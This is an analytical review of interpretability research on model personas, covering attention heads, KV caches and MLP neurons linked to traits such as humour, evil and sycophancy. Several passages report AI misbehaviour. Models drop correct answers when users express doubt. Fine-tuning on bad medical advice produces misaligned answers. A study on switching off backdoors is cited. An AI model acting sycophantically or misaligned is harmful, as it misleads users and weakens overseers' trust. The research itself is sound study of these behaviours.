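Marks and colleagues propose that models can represent characters and that the Assistant character's traits largely explain how an AI assistant behaves, although they are unsure how complete that explanation is. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that personas are an especially tractable way to steer how a model generalizes to new situations.

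One objection is that models do things no character would do. They have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and some have contradicted themselves within a few lines about whether 3 + 5 is 8. Marks and colleagues reply that the network is portraying a sensible Assistant but doing it badly, just as an author who is wrong about the boiling point of water will write a scientist who is wrong about it too. This is reasonable, but the same reply could explain away almost any strange behaviour. The theory's best support therefore comes from results that could have contradicted it, such as the finding that explicitly asking for insecure code prevents the broad misalignment.

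Marks and colleagues themselves report a harder case for the theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model likes and one it strongly dislikes. The model completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model was close to even. So the Assistant's preferences affected words that weren't the Assistant's own. Marks and colleagues suggest that its traits may leak into everything the network writes, but they accept that the network itself may have acquired preferences. If it has, a complete map of persona space would still leave out part of what determines the model's behaviour.

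*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true of current models but objects to relying on it for superintelligent ones. Training data contain no examples of a superintelligent AI, so the model would have to extrapolate what a superintelligent Assistant is like, and the result may not be what people would want. Marks and colleagues propose adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data to give the model better examples to extrapolate from. But people or present-day models would have to write those stories, so the data would still lack examples of a real superintelligent AI. Marks and colleagues also concede that much larger amounts of later training could make models less persona-like, though they did not notice this happening in 2025.

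In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to break networks down completely into interpretable components, and now also studies model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Persona-level descriptions such as the Assistant Axis belong to one of those other levels, so researchers still have to find the layers, heads and neurons behind them.

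## Layers and attention heads

Izawa and colleagues make the strongest claim that a few components control a model's personality. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they identify three attention heads in a single layer, which they call style modulation heads, and argue that these heads govern persona and style. They test six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist trait they call "loser".

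The researchers wanted to steer the model without making its text incoherent. In one example, a prompt asks Qwen to be funny about recycling, and the unsteered reply scores 88 for humour and 78 for coherence. Adding the humour vector to the residual stream at α = 1 raises humour to 91 but lowers coherence to 46. At α = 2.5, humour drops to 56 and coherence to 0.3, and much of the reply consists of the word "like". The researchers suspected that the stream contains a lot of material unrelated to the trait, which steering also amplifies, so they looked for the components that write the trait into the stream.

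### Where the trait direction turns

The team computed difference-in-means directions at the input and output of every attention and MLP block, then compared the directions from different depths. In early layers, the direction in the residual stream changes gradually. It changes sharply at the attention block of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then stays stable through the last layer.

A block can turn the trait direction sharply only by adding a large vector that points elsewhere. If the trait direction is (1, 0) and a block adds (0, 3), the result is (1, 3), which has a cosine of 0.32 with the original. Smaller additions in later layers then barely change the direction.

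The turn could reflect a change in all of the model's activations at that depth. To test this, the team averaged the activations from replies to 1,000 general questions. Llama's averages showed no such turn at layer 14. Qwen's showed a weaker pattern somewhat like the one for traits, so the evidence that the turn is specific to traits is clearer for Llama.

They also steered the output of each block separately at α = 2.5. Steering MLP outputs had very little effect. They report a large effect only at the attention blocks where the direction turns, except that hallucination in Qwen responded at layer 19. They later also list layer 15 among the Qwen layers with a significant effect, so the trait may be less concentrated than the main result implies.

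### The head contribution score

Let uᵢ be the average vector that head i writes in replies with the trait, minus its average in replies without it. Since an attention block's output is the sum of what its heads write, the block's trait vector u is the sum of these differences. The head contribution score is the dot product

$$s_i = u_i \cdot u, \qquad u = \sum_j u_j$$

Here is an invented layer with four heads and a stream of two numbers:

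| Head | uᵢ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 20 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 12 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −5 |
| Whole block | (5, 2) | 29 |

The scores add up to 29, the squared length of u, so each score is one head's contribution to that total. Heads 1 and 2 supply most of the trait vector, while head 4 subtracts from it.

A head can score high just because its output vectors are long, so the team repeated the ranking with cosines, which ignore length. The same heads stood out: heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. The main text says the same three heads lead for every trait, but the appendix lists a different set for hallucination in Qwen (heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19). The appendix also lists both a head 0 and a head 32 for Llama, which is impossible in a layer of 32 heads, so anyone repeating the work would need to check the numbering.

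The score is cheap because it requires no steering, but it shows only which heads write the difference. Later layers might ignore that difference.

### Steering and removing the heads

Steering the leading heads one at a time, at α = 7.5, raised the trait scores, so these heads are sufficient by the weak definition used here. Heads with higher contribution scores tended to have larger effects, though the most effective head varied by trait.

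To test whether the leading heads are necessary, Izawa and colleagues used system prompts to elicit the trait and set those heads' outputs to zero throughout the prompt and the reply. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge held up. Zeroing random heads did not produce a similar fall in trait scores. This is better evidence of necessity than subtracting a vector. However, the sharp fall in Qwen came from zeroing the leading heads of layers 20, 15 and 19 in sequence, so the result supports the necessity of a group of heads across three layers more than that of just three heads.

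Removing these heads leaves the model's knowledge intact, but the same heads contribute to evil, humour and defeatism, which differ in the vector that each head writes. A developer therefore can't remove Qwen's sycophancy by deleting head 5 without risking damage to its humour.

### Coherence at five steering sites

The team compared five places to steer: the stream after the MLP block, the stream after the attention block, the attention block's output before it joins the stream, the three heads, and the three heads plus others that write in the opposite direction. They either added a trait when the prompt discouraged it or subtracted a trait when the prompt asked for it.

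Each site's score is the average trait level it can reach while coherence stays at 80 or above. Suppose three steering strengths give trait and coherence scores of (20, 95), (50, 88) and (75, 70), and the comparison covers coherence from 80 to 90. The best trait score is 50 when the required coherence is between 80 and 88, and 20 when it is between 88 and 90, so the average is (8 × 50 + 2 × 20)/10 = 44. The setting with a trait score of 75 is excluded because its coherence is below 80.

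Steering the three heads scored best in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. Steering the stream after attention did best in the other three Llama conditions, which were adding evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table shows some results for adding a trait, using the more conservative of the team's two versions of the score.

| Site | Humour, Qwen | Sycophancy, Qwen | Evil, Qwen | Humour, Llama | Hallucination, Llama |
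|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after MLP | 10.7 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
| Stream after attention | 12.4 | 19.9 | 0.8 | 20.1 | 33.0 |
| Attention output | 13.3 | 24.5 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 24.9 |
| Three heads | 40.8 | 31.5 | 2.3 | 47.1 | 25.6 |
| Three heads plus opposing heads | 12.4 | 30.2 | 1.6 | 10.7 | 17.6 |

The advantage is large for humour, modest for sycophancy and absent for evil. No site in either model got above 6.1 for evil on this version of the score, so coherent evil text was hard to produce wherever the team steered.

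Adding the two opposing heads in Qwen cuts the humour score from 40.8 to 12.4, which is close to the score from steering the whole attention output. Steering boosts each head's own difference vector, so boosting an opposing head cancels part of the trait. This may explain much of the drop in the humour score when the whole attention output is steered, but it can't explain the effect of steering in general, because the sycophancy score hardly changed.

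The comparison slightly favours the heads. The team tried 13 strengths for them and 11 for the other sites, and the score depends on the best settings found. They also seem to have steered every site at the layer chosen for the heads, which for Llama was layer 14, although *Persona vectors* recommends layer 16 for steering the stream. Neither difference is likely to explain a gap as large as the one for humour.

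All of these tests used single replies, and coherence can get worse over a conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts for 20 turns. With a common method that adds a vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt instead, it fell only from 91% to 71%. Later tokens attend to earlier steered ones, so a small disturbance can build up. Nobody has shown whether steering three heads avoids this buildup.

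### Why standard benchmarks missed the collapse

Papers on steering often report scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to show that the model still works. In Izawa's experiments, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the model's text incoherent. A likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer is only one letter, while the incoherence develops over many tokens.

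Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t\right)$$

and lower is supposed to be better. The team scored the steered text with the unsteered model. A sensible reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. A reply that repeats "like" soon becomes very predictable, and at a probability of 0.9 per token its perplexity is 1.1. Broken text can therefore look excellent. In Qwen, perplexity got worse by similar amounts whether the team strengthened or weakened a trait, although coherence collapsed much faster when they strengthened it. IFEval, which checks instructions that a program can verify, such as word limits, did fall, but only after coherence had.

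The coherence rating is also flawed, because its instructions reserve 100 for replies with "no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". Steering towards hallucination therefore lowers the rating partly by definition.

### Harmful traits and larger models

The separation between style and ability is weaker for harmful traits. When the team amplified evil, sycophancy or hallucination, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the attention heads did. They conclude that harmful replies involve more than style and depend on circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and following instructions.

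In the two larger models they examined, effective steering also wasn't limited to a single layer. In Gemma-3-12B, steering the attention output worked in six layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only a few of its many MLP sub-networks for each token, it worked in layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer depended on the trait. Both models have heads with high scores, but in Qwen3 the scores didn't fully predict which heads would work well for steering. The team suggests that larger models can spread a function over more layers. These models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture, so size may not be the cause.

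### Stored character or relayed instruction

Izawa and colleagues induced every trait with a system prompt. For humour, they used one prompt with an instruction to make jokes and a "neutral" prompt with an instruction to stay serious. The experiments therefore compare two opposite instructions and don't test the model's default behaviour. Attention heads move information between tokens, so these three heads might just carry the instruction from the prompt to the reply.

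The formula for a head makes this plausible. At position t, it writes

$$\sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, M h_j$$

where hⱼ is the activation at an earlier position j (after rescaling), a_{tj} is the weight the head gives it, and M is a matrix fixed by training. M is the same whether the model is joking or despairing. A head that writes six different traits must therefore get the difference from the text it attends to. That text includes the reply so far, so the head might be picking up the jokes already made rather than the instruction to make them. Running identical replies under both prompts, as Nadaf did for reckless and careful speakers, would separate the two.

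Zeroing the leading heads in layers 20 and 15 did not lower Qwen's IFEval score, which is evidence against these heads carrying instructions in general. They could at most carry instructions about tone and manner.

Other studies show that attention does carry prompted personas. For each token, a head computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens draw on it, and a value, which holds the information they retrieve. The model stores both in the KV cache. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate in *Where is the Mind?* that in Llama 3 70B, a prediction made after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 of these key-value links to earlier positions.

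Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, gave Gemma-2-2B personas such as a lawyer or a chef and found at least one word typical of the persona in 66.7% of replies. Subtracting the persona's effect from layer 14 at the last token of the prompt lowered this only to 62.5%, while deleting the persona's description lowered it to 4.2%. The subtraction changed little because later tokens could still attend to the description.

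In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play a terse nurse, then replaced its cached keys and values with those from a run in which it played an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. Replacing them in layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of the graduate's typical phrases per 100 words, in reasonably varied text. Replacing early layers produced almost none, and replacing late layers produced 10.5 in very repetitive text. Layers 9 to 20 include Izawa's layer 14, but replacing only layers 13 to 16 produced just 5.6. The evidence is thin because it covers one pair of characters and one question, and the typical phrases include "um" and "oh no", which might also appear in text degraded by the intervention.

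### Traits with no description in the prompt

Attention can transmit a trait even when the prompt doesn't request it. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then had each original model generate text using its fine-tuned version's KV cache, and vice versa. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0% before. The original model reached 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned cache for the whole text. Giving the fine-tuned model the original cache removed most of the misalignment. Skills such as extracting data from text generally did not transfer this way.

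Much of the change came from a few tokens that were identical in every training example, including parts of the system prompt and the markers between speakers' turns. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to store the trait at those positions, where later tokens could retrieve it. A trait can therefore be both learned in training and relayed from the prompt. The models relied less on the cache after full fine-tuning or training at a higher learning rate, so the finding may not extend to the much heavier training that produces an assistant.

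Sycophancy is a useful case because models show it without being told to. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked factual questions, expressed doubt about the answers, and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. They steered against sycophancy at different sites:

| Steering site | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
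| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

This partly replicates Izawa's result in different models and with a different method. The team chose heads by how well a probe could detect sycophancy from them. The benefit in Gemma is small, and in Llama a random direction achieved about a third of the benefit. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's expression of doubt, so they seem more likely to carry information about social pressure than to store sycophancy.

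Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, provide stronger counter-evidence. They used prompts to produce three kinds of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B: warm accommodation, strategic flattery and avoidance of conflict. Of the 96 heads they examined, 26 mattered more for warm accommodation than for the other kinds, but none was specific to flattery or conflict avoidance. Removing all the leading heads for warm accommodation at once caused less than 5% of the disruption caused by removing the whole layer. Yet adding eight directions to the residual stream reproduced 98% of flattery's effect. A few directions can therefore reproduce a trait even when no small set of heads accounts for it.

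The 5% figure doesn't directly contradict the sharp fall Izawa's team found. Jain and colleagues measured changes in next-token probabilities, most of which have nothing to do with sycophancy, while Izawa's team scored the trait in whole replies.

### An experiment on the default persona

Researchers could test whether the style modulation heads produce the model's own character by zeroing them without prompting the model for a trait. They would need to choose a trait the model already shows strongly, such as patience, and use an empty system prompt, because Qwen's chat format otherwise inserts one describing the model as a helpful assistant. They would measure patience with the three heads zeroed and with three random heads from the same layer zeroed, then repeat both measurements while prompting the model to be patient.

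If the heads only carry information from instructions in the prompt, zeroing them should reduce the patience the model shows when prompted to be patient, but not its default patience. If default patience also falls, the heads are necessary for at least part of the Assistant's character. The researchers could then block the heads' attention to one part of the text at a time. If patience falls when the heads can't attend to the turn markers, that would suggest that training causes the model to encode the Assistant's manner at those positions, as Loos and Eberle found for newly trained traits.

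The existing results can't replace this test. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that prompted and fine-tuned personalities give similar activations at every layer, with cosines above 0.90. This is weak evidence that the two match, or that findings about prompted traits carry over to trained ones, because different personas can have even higher cosines. Jain and colleagues found about 0.99 between different personas responding to the same situation, since most of an activation reflects the situation.

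Jain's team also compared prompted sycophancy with sycophancy that arose from the situation alone. Probes trained on one form detected the other poorly until the researchers removed a constant offset, after which accuracy reached 81.7% at layer 22. The two forms overlap but use somewhat different directions, so heads that carry one may not carry all of the other.

### How deep in the network traits appear

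Models have different numbers of layers, so depth is easier to compare as a share of the network. *DPN-LE* (2026), listed in the table, looked for the depth at which MLP activations for high and low levels of the Big Five traits separate.

| Study and model | Finding | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DPN-LE*, Llama-3-8B | High and low trait levels begin to separate | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| *DPN-LE*, Qwen2.5-7B | High and low trait levels begin to separate | 14 of 28 | 50% |
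| Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Replacing the cache transfers a persona | 9–20 of 32 | 28–63% |
| Izawa and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Trait direction turns | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Izawa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Trait direction turns | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Jain and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | Kinds of sycophancy are most distinct | 18 of 42 | 43% |
| Jain and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | Removing their directions has most effect | 22–26 of 42 | 52–62% |
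| Jain and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | The choice of words settles | 32–33 of 42 | 76–79% |

Most of these results point to the middle of the network, and *The Geometry of Persona* (2025) also finds that steering works best there, at layers 14 to 16. But they come from different kinds of measurement. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but removing them there had little effect on the output. Removing them a few layers later had about 80 times as much effect, so the layer with the best probe accuracy was the wrong place to intervene.

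Some information about personality is readable at much earlier layers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* found that a probe could identify which Big Five trait a questionnaire item concerns by about 20% of the way through the model's layers. This doesn't conflict with the later depths in the table, because recognising that a question is about extraversion is much easier than giving an extraverted answer. Personas also seem to become more distinct with depth. In Llama, *Many Are My Names* (2026) counted 57 autoencoder features shared between personas at layer 7, 38 at layer 15 and 22 at layer 23.

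Bhandari and colleagues argue against always steering at one middle layer, because the most responsive layer varies with the trait, the model and even the prompt. Their method gives 80% of the steering weight to a layer chosen in advance for each trait and 20% to the layer that responds most to the current prompt. However, they choose each layer by how much a small change to its activations shifts the model's next-token predictions. This doesn't measure whether the shift expresses the trait, so a layer could rank first just because it is easy to disrupt.

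## Single neurons

Izawa and colleagues found that steering the outputs of MLP blocks one at a time had very little effect. But two other teams substantially changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's Big Five scores by editing only MLP neurons. They edited many layers at once, which probably explains the difference, because small additions to the residual stream could build up. The two teams disagree about how many neurons must be edited to change the scores.

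### Two rules for choosing neurons

In Llama and most other recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a_i = g_i\,u_i, \qquad g_i = \phi(x \cdot p_i), \qquad u_i = x \cdot q_i$$

Here x is the block's input, pᵢ and qᵢ are weights fixed by training, and φ keeps large positive numbers almost unchanged while shrinking negative ones towards zero. The neuron adds almost nothing to the stream when its gate, gᵢ, is near zero. When gᵢ is well above zero, the neuron adds its output vector if uᵢ is positive and subtracts it if uᵢ is negative.

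Deng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, describe the older method, NPTI, which they first released in 2024. They had the model answer about 36,000 questions per trait, after reading a description of someone high or low on that trait. Over the n tokens of the replies, they counted how often each neuron's gate was above zero:

$$\mathrm{Pr}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g_{i,t} > 0], \qquad \delta_i = \mathrm{Pr}_i^{+} - \mathrm{Pr}_i^{-}$$

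NPTI assigns a neuron to the high pole if δ is above 10 percentage points and to the low pole if it is below −10. To make the model more extraverted, it changes the gates of both groups:

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + \gamma\, g_i^{95} f(\delta_i) \;\;\text{(extraverted)}, \qquad g_i \leftarrow \min(0, g_i) \;\;\text{(introverted)}$$

The number g⁹⁵ is the 95th percentile of that gate's usual values, f gives more weight to neurons with a larger δ, and γ sets the strength.

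Zheng and colleagues developed the newer method in *DPN-LE*. It needs only 1,000 pairs of prompts per trait. For each neuron, it takes the difference between the average activations for the two poles, and also divides that difference by the pooled standard deviation to get Cohen's d:

$$s_i = \bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}, \qquad d_i = \frac{s_i}{\mathrm{SD}_i}$$

The method selects a neuron if

$$|d_i| > 0.8 \quad\text{and}\quad |s_i| > \tau$$

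where τ is the 99.5th percentile of |s|. It then adds γsᵢ to each selected neuron, or subtracts it to push the other way.

The two rules can choose entirely different neurons, as these invented examples show:

| | Gate open, extraverted | Gate open, introverted | Mean activation, extraverted | Mean activation, introverted | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 90% | 90% | 5 | 1 | 2 |
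| Neuron B | 45% | 30% | 0.0045 | 0.0030 | 0.005 |

NPTI does not select neuron A, whose gate is open equally often in both cases, but does select neuron B, which barely does anything. DPN-LE would exclude B, whose d is 0.3. It would select A, whose d is 2, if its difference of 4 is among the largest.

The teams also recorded activations at different times. NPTI counts open gates while the model writes. DPN-LE records activations at the last token of a prompt containing the personality description, before the reply begins. The neurons it identifies may therefore respond to the instruction to act extraverted, although editing them does change what the model writes.

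### How large a share of the model

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. These are the average counts for the five traits:

| | High-pole neurons | Low-pole neurons | One pole, share of all neurons | Both poles, share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI | 21,223 | 22,140 | 4.6–4.8% | 9.5% |
| DPN-LE | 711 | 713 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.31% |

Both methods edit the two groups together, so the last column is the fairer measure of how much of the model they change. Zheng and colleagues put their share at about 0.5%, which is correct for the 20 layers they edit (1,424 of 286,720 neurons).

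The 0.5% figure follows from the choice of cut-off. Setting it at the 99.5th percentile keeps about 72 of a layer's 14,336 neurons, whatever those neurons do. The effect-size rule then removes almost none of them (1 to 4% in the noisiest cases examined). Used alone, the effect-size rule would keep many more neurons. At layer 12, between 21% of neurons (for agreeableness) and 40% (for openness) have a d beyond 0.8. In layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, the range is 34 to 50%. By the usual standard for a large effect, then, a sizeable part of the layer distinguishes the two poles.

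DPN-LE is best understood as steering with a trimmed trait direction. The list of all the sᵢ in a layer is a difference-in-means vector, and the method sets all but its 72 or so largest entries to zero. Even if the entries were random draws from a bell curve, the top 0.5% would hold about 5% of the vector's squared length, and the trimmed vector would have a cosine of 0.22 with the full one. A much higher share would be good evidence that a few neurons carry the trait, but Zheng and colleagues do not report the share.

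The paper does report results for different cut-offs with γ fixed at 1. With 0.1% of neurons per layer, the average trait score was 7.55 out of 10. With 0.5% it was 8.59, and with 3% it was 8.68, but fluency fell from 9.33 to 7.78. The paper concludes that a small set of specific neurons works better than a larger, less specific one. However, adding neurons at a fixed γ also increases the total push. A fairer test would lower γ for the larger set until the pushes matched, and also include 72 randomly chosen neurons per layer.

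### What the edits cost

On PersonalityBench, NPTI scored 9.43 and DPN-LE 9.11. A prompt with one adjective scored 8.69, and a longer description written by ChatGPT scored 9.35, so neither neuron method did much better than a good prompt. Deng and colleagues tested other models and found that NPTI beat prompting on all five traits in Qwen2.5-7B, but on only about half of the measures in Mistral and Gemma.

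Zheng and colleagues then tested the edited Llama on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The unedited model answered 75.4% of GSM8K and 66.4% of TriviaQA correctly. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the five traits. The weighted version of DPN-LE gives neurons with a smaller effect size a slightly weaker push.

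| Test and direction | NPTI | DPN-LE | DPN-LE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, towards the high pole | −16.0 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| GSM8K, towards the low pole | −40.8 | −5.1 | −5.9 |
| TriviaQA, towards the high pole | −5.1 | −6.2 | −4.0 |
| TriviaQA, towards the low pole | −6.5 | −8.2 | −5.9 |

DPN-LE harms maths performance much less than NPTI does, but its unweighted version harms factual recall slightly more. So editing about thirty times fewer neurons does not reliably preserve the model's other abilities.

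The maths comparison is also less favourable to DPN-LE than it looks. Its trait score of 9.11 uses the best strength for each trait and pole, between 0.8 and 1.5, but the side effects in the table were measured at a fixed strength of 0.8. At that strength the trait score was 8.02, lower than a single adjective in the prompt achieved. NPTI ran at 1.4, but its γ multiplies a different quantity, so the two strengths can't be compared directly. A sensible comparison would match the methods on trait score and then measure the side effects. At its best settings, DPN-LE scored 9.08 for fluency, against 9.86 for NPTI.

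NPTI's losses vary widely. Pushing the model to be less open cut its maths score by 66 points, to about 9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that suppressing a trait takes a more complex change than enhancing one, but enhancing neuroticism cut the score by 27.6 points and suppressing it by only 15.1. For all five traits, NPTI's losses were larger when it made the model less like an ordinary assistant (closed-minded, careless, withdrawn, hostile or anxious). A model playing someone incurious might skip the working, which would lower its score without damaging its arithmetic. But for every trait except extraversion, DPN-LE caused larger losses when enhancing the trait than when suppressing it, so the pattern may come from how NPTI edits the model rather than from the traits.

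The same paper claims that neurons are "multifunctional", serving both personality and general knowledge. This claim rests partly on a plot in which prompts for opposite poles form two clusters with some overlap. Each point in the plot is a prompt, so the overlap cannot show what any neuron does. The drops in performance on GSM8K and TriviaQA are better evidence, though they show only that the edit as a whole affects knowledge and reasoning.

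By the five tests, both sets of neurons are readable and sufficient, but neither is very selective. Zheng and colleagues never test silencing alone, so they have no result on necessity, and their evidence on stability is mixed. Their method works in a second model, but it did poorly at making Llama answer a 300-item questionnaire as particular people had. Its total error was 6.75, compared with 3.50 for NPTI, which had the advantage of using each person's answers to a shorter questionnaire.

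### Pushing every neuron in a model

The *Neuron Persona Library* tests what each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B can do alone, which neither method shows. It raised each neuron's activation and then lowered it, asked the model "Who are you?" each time, and had Claude Haiku 5.5 sort the 884,736 replies. In 34,220 of them (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when the activation of neuron 271 in layer 7 was raised.

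The size of the push matters a great deal here. If wₙ is the neuron's output vector, the experiment adds

$$h \leftarrow h \pm \alpha\, r\, \frac{w_n}{\lVert w_n \rVert}$$

where r is the median length of the residual stream at that layer. Dividing by the length of wₙ gives every neuron in a layer an equally long push, even one whose output vector is tiny. The first attempt uses α = 1.25, so the push is longer than the stream itself. Suppose that the two are at right angles and r = 1. The result then has length √(1 + 1.25²) = 1.6 and a cosine of only 0.62 with the original activation, against 0.78 with the neuron's vector. In other words, the activation now points more towards the neuron's output than towards anything that the model had computed.

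If a push made the reply incoherent, it was retried at strengths of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and the library records the strongest version that still gave a coherent answer. This took 1,891,603 replies in total, or just over two attempts per push. The library therefore describes how the model behaves near the point where it breaks down, not what a neuron contributes when it fires at its normal strength.

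The results also depend on a single prompt, and identity is unusually easy to dislodge with a short question. They don't show whether the same neurons would change the model's warmth or honesty in a long conversation. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the makers processed them in a different batch. They reran 580 clear personas in three batch arrangements and reproduced 536, or 92%. If that rate held throughout, about 2,600 of the 34,220 personas would fail to reproduce. The less clear ones may well be more fragile, and no human has checked the labels.

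The most useful missing experiment is to push in random directions, a comparison that the library's account of its method doesn't list. This control has changed the conclusion in other work. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular phrase) in 16 models, and found that one plausible direction, built from a probe, worked no better than random ones.

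For the library, 10,000 random pushes of the same length, with the same retries, would be enough to estimate the rate of non-AI identities to within about 0.4 percentage points. If that rate were also near 3.9%, the personas would be evidence more about how Qwen responds to a violent disturbance than about neurons. If it were near zero, the output vectors of neurons would be special directions for the model. It would still be worth checking whether the smallpox neuron normally fires on text about viruses, because a random direction, which has no such link to related text, could produce an equally strange answer.

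Even taken at face value, the library is poor evidence that identity has a location. Each neuron is pushed twice, so the 34,220 personas come from at least 17,110 different neurons. If that many neurons can each displace the Assistant, the Assistant isn't stored in any one of them.

### The renewed case for neurons

Researchers turned to directions and autoencoder features largely because single neurons had seemed uninterpretable. In 2023, Cammarata's automated interpretability project at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition seemed to explain why the share was so low.

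Cammarata now rejects that explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because they have opposite effects on the stream. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

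Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out from one pattern into its neighbours during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call the combination arbitrary. The argument also draws on an older image model, in which Cammarata and Chris Olah had once described a car detector spreading into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron uses the combination of car and dog to recover the car.

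The 90% figure depends on judgements about how weak an activation can be and still count, and about what counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and readers would disagree about whether these form one theme or several. The essay warns against relying on the figure too heavily.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides most of its MLP neurons into sub-networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one dominant role, though the team accepts that some do combine unrelated roles.

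They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether it could be used to predict the neuron's activations. A judge model that had read the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text will usually be about something else. In a harder test, they removed the neuron and substituted the activations that the judge predicted for it. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such substitution could repair.

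Neurons also do well as parts of circuits, the sets of components behind a particular behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They set every neuron outside a candidate circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

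$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, which makes the circuit as compact as one made of autoencoder features. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP block's output needed roughly 100 times as many parts to reach about the same quality. Results from those output coordinates are therefore a poor reason to dismiss neurons.

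This shows sufficiency in the strict sense, which the weaker steering tests don't. But subject-verb agreement involves choosing one word, whereas warmth develops over a whole reply, and there is no reason to assume that 200 neurons would be enough for it.

### Reading a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that earlier researchers paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to what it outputs. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". The two inputs look unrelated without the neuron's output.

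Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in many texts to estimate how a vector added at one layer usually affects the model's output. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning at most layers.

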